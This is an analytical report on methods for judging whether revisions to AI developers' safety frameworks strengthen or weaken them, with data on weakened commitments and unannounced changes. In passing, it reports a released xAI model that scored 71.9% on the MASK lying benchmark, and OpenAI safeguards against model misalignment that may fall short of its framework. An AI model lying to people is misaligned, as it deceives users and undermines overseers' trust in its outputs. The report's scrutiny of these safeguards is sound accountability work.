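SaferAI acknowledges a more basic limit. It checks whether a framework describes a process but cannot tell whether the process is good. A developer can score well by defining a capability threshold clearly, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it before release. It can also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems.

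If a developer doubles the level of ability at which its safeguards apply, its mark stays the same as long as it defines the new level as carefully as the old one. That change could be much more dangerous than keeping the old level but describing it more loosely, which would lower the mark. A rubric of this kind is best at detecting changes in how clearly and firmly a developer commits itself, which is the first of the four meanings of "stronger".

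Longer documents also have an advantage, because higher scores require more detail. Developers now have legal reasons to write more detailed frameworks, so scores could rise across the industry without any change in what companies do.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, tried to get closer to quality in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They propose seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them concrete:

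- Two criteria, credibility and robustness, ask whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, including when circumstances change.
- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company can and will follow it, and whether the people responsible have the resources and independence they need.
- The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, are about whether outsiders can judge for themselves.

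Graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). A threshold that no dangerous model would reach in time should get a poor grade for credibility, however well the developer defines it. Graders using SaferAI's rubric can't record this difference between a well-defined threshold and a credible one.

The drawback of scoring with a rubric is that graders have to judge things the framework's text doesn't settle. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest three ways to organize the grading. In a survey, experts grade the framework separately. In a Delphi study, they grade it over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's answers. In an audit, an assessor examines the company from the inside, which is probably the only way to find out whether it follows its own rules.

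The same experts should grade both versions, preferably in the same sitting. Otherwise a lower grade could mean that the framework got worse, that a stricter expert joined the panel, or that the same experts now expect more because models have become more capable. Higher expectations can be justified, because a safeguard that was credible in 2024 may not be in 2026. Even an unchanged framework can therefore deserve a lower grade. To isolate the effect of the revision, the experts should judge both texts against the same models.

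### The AI Safety Index

The best-known review of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in six domains.

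One of these domains, safety frameworks, has four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, but the grading works quite differently. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and awards a letter grade for the domain. The institute averages these grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and each full letter below it is a point less. It publishes the average and keeps individual grades confidential.

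The institute kept its indicators for safety frameworks the same as in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, so the two sets of grades are at least roughly comparable:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
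| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

The winter and summer grades appear to be the only ones published from before and after Anthropic's rewrite. The winter panel graded the company while version 2.2 was in force. By the summer deadline the company had reached version 3.3, and its grade went up.

Yet the summer edition also criticizes that rewrite. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the retreat in version 3.0. One or more reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel seems to have decided that Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits outweighed this retreat. Outsiders can't check how the panel reached that judgment, because the grades are confidential and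 each reviewer chooses their own weights.

NPR reported in July 2026 that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. The story was most likely based on this review, since the review came out the same month and made the same finding. But two of the four companies named had improved their grades in the domain the finding concerns.

OpenAI is on that list even though it did not replace its Preparedness Framework between the two editions, so the criticism must refer to an earlier revision or to something OpenAI published elsewhere. The finding doesn't come from comparing the winter and summer texts, although it appears in an edition that shows how grades have changed since winter.

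Small changes in the table are hard to interpret. If one of the seven reviewers raises a grade by a full letter, the average goes up by about 0.14 points. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so one reviewer's change can give a company a different grade if it was already close to a boundary.

The grades also depend on things other than the frameworks. Alibaba Cloud went from an F to a D- without having a published framework, and the Future of Life Institute explains that the company's rating mostly reflects Chinese regulation. A company's grade could also rise because a government passed a law or because the company answered more of the survey. The most useful part of the Index for judging a revision is its written criticisms, which name particular commitments that a reader can look up in both versions.

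## Counting firm commitments

A developer can keep every topic in its framework and still commit to less by changing "we will" to "we may". Counting firm commitments measures this change. The reader collects every sentence in which the developer makes a commitment, grades each by the strength of its wording, and compares the totals for the two versions.

### Which sentences count, and how strongly

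The codebook that Zhu finalised in September 2026 has explicit rules for both steps. Zhu wrote them to match individual commitments across versions, but they also work for a simple count. A sentence qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Its subject is the developer, which can appear as "we", the company's name or a named internal role.
- It contains a verb such as "will", "must", "intend", "aim", "may", "consider" or "plan", or describes a practice in the present tense.

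Conditional promises of the form "if X, we will Y" qualify. Descriptions of risks, definitions, other parties' duties and reports of past evaluations don't. Zhu then grades the wording on a ladder of obligation:

| Strength | Wording |
|---|---|
| Firm | must, will, commit to, or a practice stated in the present tense |
| Intention | intend to, aim to, expect to |
| Discretion | may, could, consider |
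| Advice | recommend, encourage |

Zhu puts present-tense statements at the top because he reads them, in a policy document, as standing commitments. This is a sensible default, but it's generous to developers because "We test our models" could be a promise to keep testing them or only a description of what the company did that month.

The rules have some gaps. "Plan" makes a sentence qualify but isn't on the ladder, and "would" is in neither list. Anyone counting has to decide in advance how to handle such cases and apply the same decisions to both versions. "Would" matters a great deal in the revision below.

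### xAI's 2025 revision

xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* in February 2025 (xAI, 2025). The final *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) followed in August and included no explanation of what had changed. The company has since replaced that version too, most recently with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August texts and found that xAI had weakened its commitments in two main ways. It dropped a promise to have external red teams test its safeguards, and it replaced "would" with "may" in several places. For example, xAI wrote in February that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event, but in August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it determined this was warranted.

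A count also has to include changes in the other direction. The table below grades thirteen of the changed provisions, treating "would" as the conditional form of "will".

| Provision | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Test safeguards with external red teams | Firm | Absent |
| Publish material changes to benchmarks or thresholds | Firm | Absent |
| Act to prevent an imminent harmful event | Firm | Discretion |
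| Notify law enforcement | Firm | Discretion |
| Cut off accounts involved in the event | Firm | Discretion |
| Shut down a system that makes catastrophe more likely | Firm | Discretion |
| Review the event afterwards | Firm | Discretion |
| Use public benchmarks of dangerous knowledge | Intention | Firm |
| Check that the benchmarks are reliable | Intention | Firm |
| Secure models against theft by non-state actors | Intention | Firm |
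| Assign owners to risks | Intention | Firm |
| Limit some features to trusted users | Intention | Firm |
| Use listed safeguards, such as input filters | Discretion | Firm |

Whether xAI's revision appears to weaken or strengthen its framework depends on how one reads the February version, which introduced its emergency measures with the words "including potentially the following steps". If those steps count as firm commitments, the total falls from seven to six, and the framework appears slightly weaker. If they were only potential, the only firm commitment in that passage is the general one to act. February's total is then three, and the revision appears to have doubled it.

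Stelling and colleagues don't quote that introduction, so the February promise to call the police looks firmer in their comparison than it was. But the general commitment to act did become discretionary, no matter how one reads the individual steps.

Their evidence on external testing also needs careful reading. They compare the February promise that xAI "will" test its safeguards with outsiders to an August sentence saying that it "may also provide" unredacted documents to external red teams. xAI removed the promise, but the August sentence is not a weaker version of it, because the February draft already contained almost the same sentence about documents, also with "may". The company still says that it continually evaluates how well its models resist attack, which Zhu treats as the weakened remainder of the old promise.

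The total number of commitments can be a poor guide to whether a framework has become stronger. Zhu counted 42 commitments of any strength in the February draft and 43 in the August text, but 17 had weakened or disappeared, 10 had become stronger and 7 were new. By his count, Google DeepMind's total rose from 33 to 39 between versions 2.0 and 3.0, even though 17 commitments were weakened or removed and only 7 were strengthened.

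### What a count gets wrong

Counting commitments gives trivial and vital promises the same weight. In February xAI wrote that it "will explore" an experimental ID system for AI agents, then dropped this in August. On the ladder, this counts as much as the loss of external safety testing. A firmly worded sentence can also commit a company to almost nothing. In August xAI added the sentence "We will also balance various factors when making deployment decisions", which qualifies as a firm commitment but rules out no decision the company might want to make.

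Weighting commitments by importance would help, but people would dispute the weights, as they do with rubrics. A simpler remedy is to report separate counts for testing, security, emergencies and so on, and to name the firm commitments that disappeared. Readers can then decide how much a commitment such as an agent ID system matters.

Totals also depend on where one commitment ends and the next begins. xAI's emergency passage could count as one promise to respond or as five separate promises, and counting it as one instead of five reverses the verdict in the table above. Zhu grouped 392 changes from eight revisions by document section and got 170 units. Developers can raise their totals by writing longer lists, whether or not they mean to. Whoever is counting can limit this by setting a rule in advance, such as one commitment for each separate action, and by combining repeated promises. For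 example, xAI's promise to check its benchmarks appears in two chapters, and the table counts it once.

Escape clauses are harder to handle because they often appear far from the commitments they qualify. In the August framework, for example, xAI sets its firm limit on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Later in the same chapter, it reserves the right to "change its approach from that listed above" to make improvements. On the last page, it adds that the benefits of a release could conceivably outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. Neither clause changes the verb in the commitment, so the limit still counts as firm. The clause about benefits was already in the February draft, so a comparison shouldn't treat it as new.

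The inclusion rule can miss important sentences. In February, xAI wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" its model, Grok, scored within the stated thresholds. A strict counter would leave this sentence out because its subject is "safeguards" and it reads like a definition. But it set the standard for xAI's stated intention to have adequate safeguards before release. In August, xAI wrote instead that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results, which is much looser.

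Sometimes a weaker verb makes a framework stricter. xAI lets some trusted users make requests that its models would otherwise refuse. In February it said it "will allow" this, and in August it said it "may selectively allow" it. This counts as a weakening on the ladder, although xAI is now less committed to making exceptions to its safeguards. At the same time, xAI added large enterprise customers to its examples of trusted users, which widens the exception. Zhu decided against grading verbs alone partly because of changes like this. Most of the material changes he found involved who must act, what a commitment covers or what follows from a result.

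The document's scope also matters. xAI expected its February draft to apply only to future models "not currently in development", so even its firm promises covered nothing that the company had built or was building. The August framework has no such restriction, which is arguably a bigger strengthening than any of the six in the table.

### Affordance analysis

Another way to grade commitments is to ask what a policy lets each person do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The approach comes from affordance theory, which began in psychology as an account of how objects make some actions possible or likely. A football makes a game possible, but only for people who can play and want to.

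Their method sorts the effects of a policy into these categories:

| Code | Effect on the actor | Example from OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Requires an action, with no way around it | None found |
| Request | Calls for an action that the actor can avoid | Testing for help with cyberattacks |
| Encourage or discourage | Makes an action more or less likely | Releasing models of "medium" capability (encouraged) |
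| Allow | Leaves the choice open | The chief executive rejecting safety advice |
| Refuse | Rules an action out, with no way around it | The safety advisory group blocking the chief executive |

Coggins and colleagues checked which risks OpenAI's framework covers by comparing it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. They then coded what the framework means for three actors: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or their designee), its internal safety advisory group, and the board committee responsible for safety.

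Coggins and colleagues found no demands on anyone. Leadership appoints the advisory group, controls the resources for testing, and can reject the group's recommendations or decide without consulting it. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, but Coggins and colleagues code its oversight as a request because nothing guarantees that it will step in. The one "refuse" in their results restricts the advisory group, which cannot delay a decision by leadership.

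The main advantage over counting verbs comes from recording who each provision binds. Under OpenAI's framework, the board "may reverse a decision", which counts as discretionary on the ladder. But this power constrains the chief executive, so removing it would make the framework weaker.

The finding by Coggins and colleagues that OpenAI's framework demands nothing is less informative than it sounds. They classify nothing in it as a demand partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no published policy could demand anything, and no revision could add or remove a demand. They also wrote before SB 53 took effect, and its fines weaken the case for treating every promise as optional.

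The claim that OpenAI encourages the release of "medium" models is also questionable. It rests on the company's decision to drop the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational role. "Allows" seems more accurate than "encourages", because the policy has no extra requirements for such models.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one framework and three actors, and that they did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with regulation. They also did not code OpenAI's earlier beta version, so their results don't show whether version 2 is weaker than the beta. Someone could code both versions to compare them. OpenAI replaced the beta version's limit on release with a decision by leadership, which is a change from "refuse" to "allow" if a written rule can count as "refuse" at all.

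### The argument over discretion

Both methods treat discretion as a weakness, but developers have reasons for wanting it. The simplest is that the science is unsettled, so a company that promises a particular safeguard today may find next year that it doesn't work. Stelling and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Their peer ceiling is 74% for security measures but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. They suggest that security teams can rely on established cybersecurity practice, while people working on misuse have no equivalent.

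Rigid promises can also distort a company's judgment of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the danger.

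Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and argued for Anthropic's rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original goal was to push companies to work urgently on safeguards. Commitments don't have to be "ironclad" to do this, as long as a company would be embarrassed to fall short of them.

The main objection to discretion is that outsiders can't check a promise that leaves the choice to the company. Suppose xAI learned of an imminent attack and told nobody. Under the August wording, it would have complied with its framework, because it had said only that it "may" notify the police. A regulator would have no violation to punish. Karnofsky's argument doesn't justify this kind of wording, since a company can't be embarrassed about missing a standard it never set.

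People may also have relied on a promise being firm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to them had been consistent. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments, so Karnofsky's view of what they meant can't settle what Anthropic promised.

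The case for discretion is much stronger for some commitments than for others. A company doesn't need better science to decide whether to report an imminent attack, and reporting is easy enough that it has little reason to deny the danger. The argument that firm commitments distort judgment works best when crossing a threshold would trigger something costly, such as a pause. Even then, discretion doesn't remove the commercial pressure. A company that would hesitate to declare a threshold crossed might also hesitate to act when the decision is its own.

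Developers can keep some flexibility and still give outsiders something to check. OpenAI's version 2 says that the company "could" adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability, but only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announces it publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim. Outsiders can at least see whether there was an announcement. On the ladder, this "could" gets the same grade as xAI's "may notify", which has no condition except xAI's own judgment. Stelling and colleagues also mention having independent auditors verify what a company actually does. That could provide accountability even where the public commitments are loose, if the developer firmly commits to the audit.

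## Tracing each commitment from one version to the next

Counting a framework's firm commitments shows whether their number rose or fell, but not what happened to each one. To learn that, a reader has to match each commitment to its counterpart in the next version and record how it changed. Zhu did this for twelve revisions, and also checked whether a reader would have learned of each change from the developers' announcements and changelogs.

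### The versions Zhu compared

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, including files that they had replaced without changing the version label. He also tracked nine companion documents, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, because a commitment removed from a framework may reappear in one of them. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published only one labelled version, so they had no revisions to trace. The other seven had made nineteen revisions.

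Zhu's totals cover twelve of the nineteen revisions. Five of the other seven are Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, and he traced one of those separately as a check. The remaining two are Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0. Omitting Google DeepMind's version matters more, because it changed two of the company's four risk areas.

The resulting sheet has 710 rows, each tracing one commitment. A language model did the first round of coding using Zhu's written rules, and Zhu settled the disputed rows himself.

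### Outcomes and material changes

Each commitment gets one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Retained | No material change |
| Strengthened | It now binds the developer more, covers more, applies sooner, or gives outsiders a larger role or more information |
| Weakened | It moved the other way in at least one respect |
| Removed | The later version has no counterpart |
| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations |
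| Added | The earlier version had no counterpart |

Rewording, renumbering or moving a passage to another chapter doesn't count as a change. To be material, a change has to alter at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger that brings it into force
- the actors involved, including any third party
- the strength of the obligation, on the ladder from "must" down to "recommend"
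- what the developer discloses, and to whom
- the consequence of a particular result

Some of these decisions depend on how the developer introduces a list. If the developer uses "including", Zhu treats the list as part of the rule, so dropping an item is material. If the developer uses "for example", dropping an item changes only an illustration.

Relocation is the hardest outcome to spot. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it expected to plan security audits that included independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling to see whether its controls worked, and periodic tests by renowned experts. Version 3.0 has no equivalent passage. The nearest one is in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic said covers how it protects model weights, among other things. There, Anthropic says in general terms that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently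 reviewed. Zhu codes the commitment as relocated, though it also lost most of its detail.

A commitment can also become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and Zhu codes all such cases as weakened. Meta's version 1.1 ruled out releasing any model with a "high" risk rating externally. Version 2 allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate. Meta can now release more models, but it has spelled out what it must show first. Someone who cares most about the evidence might reasonably call this an improvement. Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed, enough to affect his main result.

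### OpenAI's promise of outside access

One promise from OpenAI's framework shows how the procedure works.

1. The coder decides whether a sentence is a commitment. In the beta version, OpenAI wrote: "We will also continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The subject is the company and the verb is "will", so this is a firm commitment. Zhu files it under third-party involvement, one of his nine subject categories.
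2. The coder looks in version 2 for the passage on the same subject. The closest match is a clause on third-party evaluation. If OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible".
3. The coder compares the two passages. Governments have disappeared from the text, and so has access for external research. Outside evaluation now depends on OpenAI's own judgment that a model needs it. The commitment is weaker.
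4. The coder reads OpenAI's account of the revision, which consists of a twelve-item changelog and an announcement. Neither mentions external or government access, so the change is silent.

Someone counting verbs would have missed this change, because OpenAI still says it "will work with third-parties" and its discretion comes from the condition before the verb.

Coders are most likely to disagree at the second step. Zhu first coded the promise as removed. He changed the code to weakened after three fresh runs of the coding all matched the promise to the clause on outside evaluation. The choice doesn't affect his totals for direction, which combine weakened and removed commitments, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to report that OpenAI had deleted the promise.

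The beta version lists external access alongside promises of independent audits of evaluation results and safety drills at least once a year. In its changelog, OpenAI mentions only the drills, which it says it is deprioritizing. A reader who relied on the changelog would learn that OpenAI had dropped the drills, but not that it had also loosened its promises on audits and external access.

OpenAI's practice has since moved the other way. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began on-site assessments of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. Version 2 does not oblige the company to continue them. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it intends to involve external organisations as it develops its approach and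 its framework. Anyone tracing commitments into the next version can check whether that intention has become one.

### Most changes are weakenings

Across the twelve revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75%.

| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Weakening share of changes |
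|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 → 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 → 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta → 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 → 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 → 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 → 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 → 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Naver 2024 → 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| xAI 10 February → 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
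| xAI February → August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| xAI August → December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 → June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| All | 536 | 230 | 76 | 75% |

Zhu's tables differ by one change for Google DeepMind's version 3.0, so the "strengthened" column adds up to 77 and that row's percentage looks slightly too high.

In three revisions, no more than half of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. xAI's revision, from August to December 2025, changed only four existing commitments, so it is weak evidence. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 are better evidence that revisions don't always mostly weaken existing commitments. Meta also added 57 commitments, which the percentages exclude.

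The 75% is a share of changes, not of commitments. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, developers weakened, removed or relocated 43%, left about the same share unchanged and strengthened 14%. The proportions vary a lot between revisions. Only 9 of the 69 commitments in Anthropic's version 2.2 reached version 3.0 without material change, compared with 27 of Microsoft's 40.

Weakenings remain the majority of changes under different assumptions. Leaving out any one developer puts their share between 67% and 78%, with the lowest figure when Anthropic is left out. Excluding the mixed changes puts it at 70%. Even if every mixed change counted as a strengthening, 177 of the 306 changes, or 58%, would be weakenings.

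It is less certain what the majority shows about the frameworks. Tracing gives every commitment the same weight, as counting does. It is also biased toward finding weakening, because a promise that already uses "will" can't move to stronger wording but can easily move to weaker wording. When a developer improves a framework by adding a new promise, that promise counts as an addition and doesn't affect the share.

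OpenAI's version 2 has the worst figure of any revision with more than one change, but the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "clearly better but underspecified". The reviewer liked its clearer account of how evaluations and safeguards fit together, and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old version had covered in one sentence. The review judged the document as a whole, including these improvements, which don't depend on what happened to the beta version's promises. Tracing checks whether OpenAI kept those promises, so both assessments can be right.

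### The silent revision rate

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The account can be a changelog, a version history, a redline or an announcement. Comments that employees make in a personal capacity don't count.

A change is *announced* if the answer is yes. It is *partially announced* if the account identifies the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, but not what happened to it. Microsoft's line about "adjusting" its update cadence is a partial announcement because a reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled. A change is *silent* if the account doesn't point to it at all.

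Zhu's silent revision rate comes in two forms, depending on how the partial announcements count. With S for silent changes, P for partially announced changes and M for all material changes:

strict rate = (S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = S / M = 118 / 392 = 30%

These figures include additions. They leave out xAI, which has never published an account of a revision and so has no rate.

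| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 → 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 → 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta → 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 → 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 → 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
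| Meta 1.1 → 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 → 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 → 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The lenient rate suits a reader who has both versions and will follow up any hint, but the strict rate is more realistic for a reader who has only the changelog.

Some of the unannounced changes are significant. In version 2, OpenAI added a footnote saying that models it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Its changelog doesn't mention the footnote. Anthropic used to promise to keep a list of capabilities that had no clear threshold yet but might call for stronger safeguards. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 without identifying the change.

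Anthropic's version 2.0 is a more contentious example. Version 1.0 committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Zhu matches this to a passage in version 2.0 about acting promptly to reduce interim risk, and codes it as a silent weakening. Anthropic had said in its announcement that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. There is some support for this in version 2.2, which still contained a promise to pause training if a model in development became too capable for the security in place. When a developer splits a broad promise into several narrower ones, matching it to a single passage can make the loss look larger than it was.

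Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a changelog mentions a topic once and the coder splits that topic into three commitments, the number of changes without a clear announcement can triple. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

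### Whether developers are quieter about weakenings

Under the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) lacked a clear announcement, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Under the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers therefore seem to mention the topic of a change about as often when they weaken a commitment as when they strengthen one, but they less often say which way the commitment moved when they weaken it. They partially announced 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

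Even the strict result is less secure than it looks. Zhu's test treats the changes as independent, although one account covers all the changes in a revision. For that reason, he gives the same test less weight elsewhere in the study. The result is supported by the gap appearing in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's version 2.0. But several of those comparisons are weak. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the two rates are 77% and 75%. The gap also depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, where coders disagreed most.

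Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way specialisation stops anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole. The people who write a changelog record only the changes they had in mind. This would make accounts patchy, but it doesn't explain why weakenings would be harder to find. The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that doesn't match what it does. That would explain why developers describe what they add more clearly than what they loosen. Zhu thinks the strict result fits decoupling, but he doesn't infer intent, since the people writing a changelog may just be keen on the new parts. There is no gap under the lenient reading, so structural secrecy might explain most of the pattern by itself.

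### Judging a revision by its changelog

By Zhu's counts, a reader relying only on clear announcements would find 57 weakenings and 26 strengthenings across the eight revisions, so 69% of the changes to existing commitments would be weakenings. The true figure is 78%. Developers' accounts therefore give roughly the right direction overall but leave out more than two-thirds of the weakenings.

A company's announcement of a single revision can mislead readers about whether the framework became stronger or weaker. For version 3.0, Google DeepMind clearly announced three of its seven strengthenings and none of its 17 weakenings. A reader of the announcement would have thought the framework had only become stronger, when it had become weaker overall. For version 3.1, the company clearly announced eight of ten strengthenings and none of six weakenings, but the framework did become stronger overall.

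A longer account of the changes doesn't seem to help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, including a long explanation of why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but clearly identified only 28 of 86 changes. Google DeepMind clearly identified 14 of 27 changes in version 3.1 with 358 words and six bullet points. Zhu argues that listing separate items matters more than length, because revisions with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, against −0.24 for the number of words). With only eight revisions, a correlation of that size could well be chance. It shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes, and Microsoft had the worst rate despite listing six items, as many as Google DeepMind.

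A redline marks every edit, so no change goes missing. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, and Zhu gives those five a silent rate of zero. It has not published one for version 3.0, by far the largest of the recent revisions. Zhu tested this on version 3.1, and the redline marked all five material changes. When he used only Anthropic's changelog and version history, one change was silent and another was only partially announced. The silent change concerned how Anthropic decides which internal models need a risk report.

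But a redline shows only that the words changed. Readers still have to separate material edits from corrections and work out whether each edit made the framework stronger or weaker, and Anthropic doesn't say which it was for those two changes. A redline of a single document also can't show that a deleted promise has moved to another document. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would mark nearly all the text, so it would probably be much less useful than for small revisions.

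Either kind of record is of little use if readers can't check it against the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three. Readers can see the changes Anthropic reports, including revised risk tiers in all four of its risk areas, but they can't compare the wording.

### The Midas Project's Watchtower

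Tracing happens after a new version comes out, and Zhu's tracing covers only safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, logs edits to their policy documents in Watchtower, including unannounced ones. In early 2025 the nonprofit noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 commitments to the Biden administration from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Comparing versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have revealed this deletion. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour the commitments.

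Watchtower also records apparent violations, which can show why a later edit matters. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how xAI set a 50% limit in August 2025 on how often a model could lie on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was built for coding. Zhu's tracing shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, and published no account of the change. An auditor with only the June text would have no number to hold the company to.

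A developer can also narrow a commitment without editing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards against misalignment might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but it called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement was meant only for models that are also capable of long-range autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If OpenAI's reading stands, the commitment covers fewer models than readers had thought, and they could not have found the change by comparing texts.

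The Midas Project has not defined what counts as a material change for its Watchtower log, or tested whether different people would log the same changes. Readers therefore can't use Watchtower to calculate how often companies weaken their frameworks, but it is a good place to find passages to trace.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing duties in California and the EU fall short of this because a developer can satisfy them with a general description.

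The evidence that the current rules haven't helped is weak. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, and one of the later five came from Naver, a South Korean company that the California law may not cover. A better argument for the duty is that listing changes is feasible. Anthropic already publishes redlines voluntarily, and the EU's AI Office receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could compare the versions itself.

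Zhu says that a redline would satisfy the duty, but this doesn't fit his definition, since a redline doesn't show whether a change makes the framework stronger or weaker. He also warns that developers could comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones. A workable rule would probably have to require both the marked text and a list of material changes.

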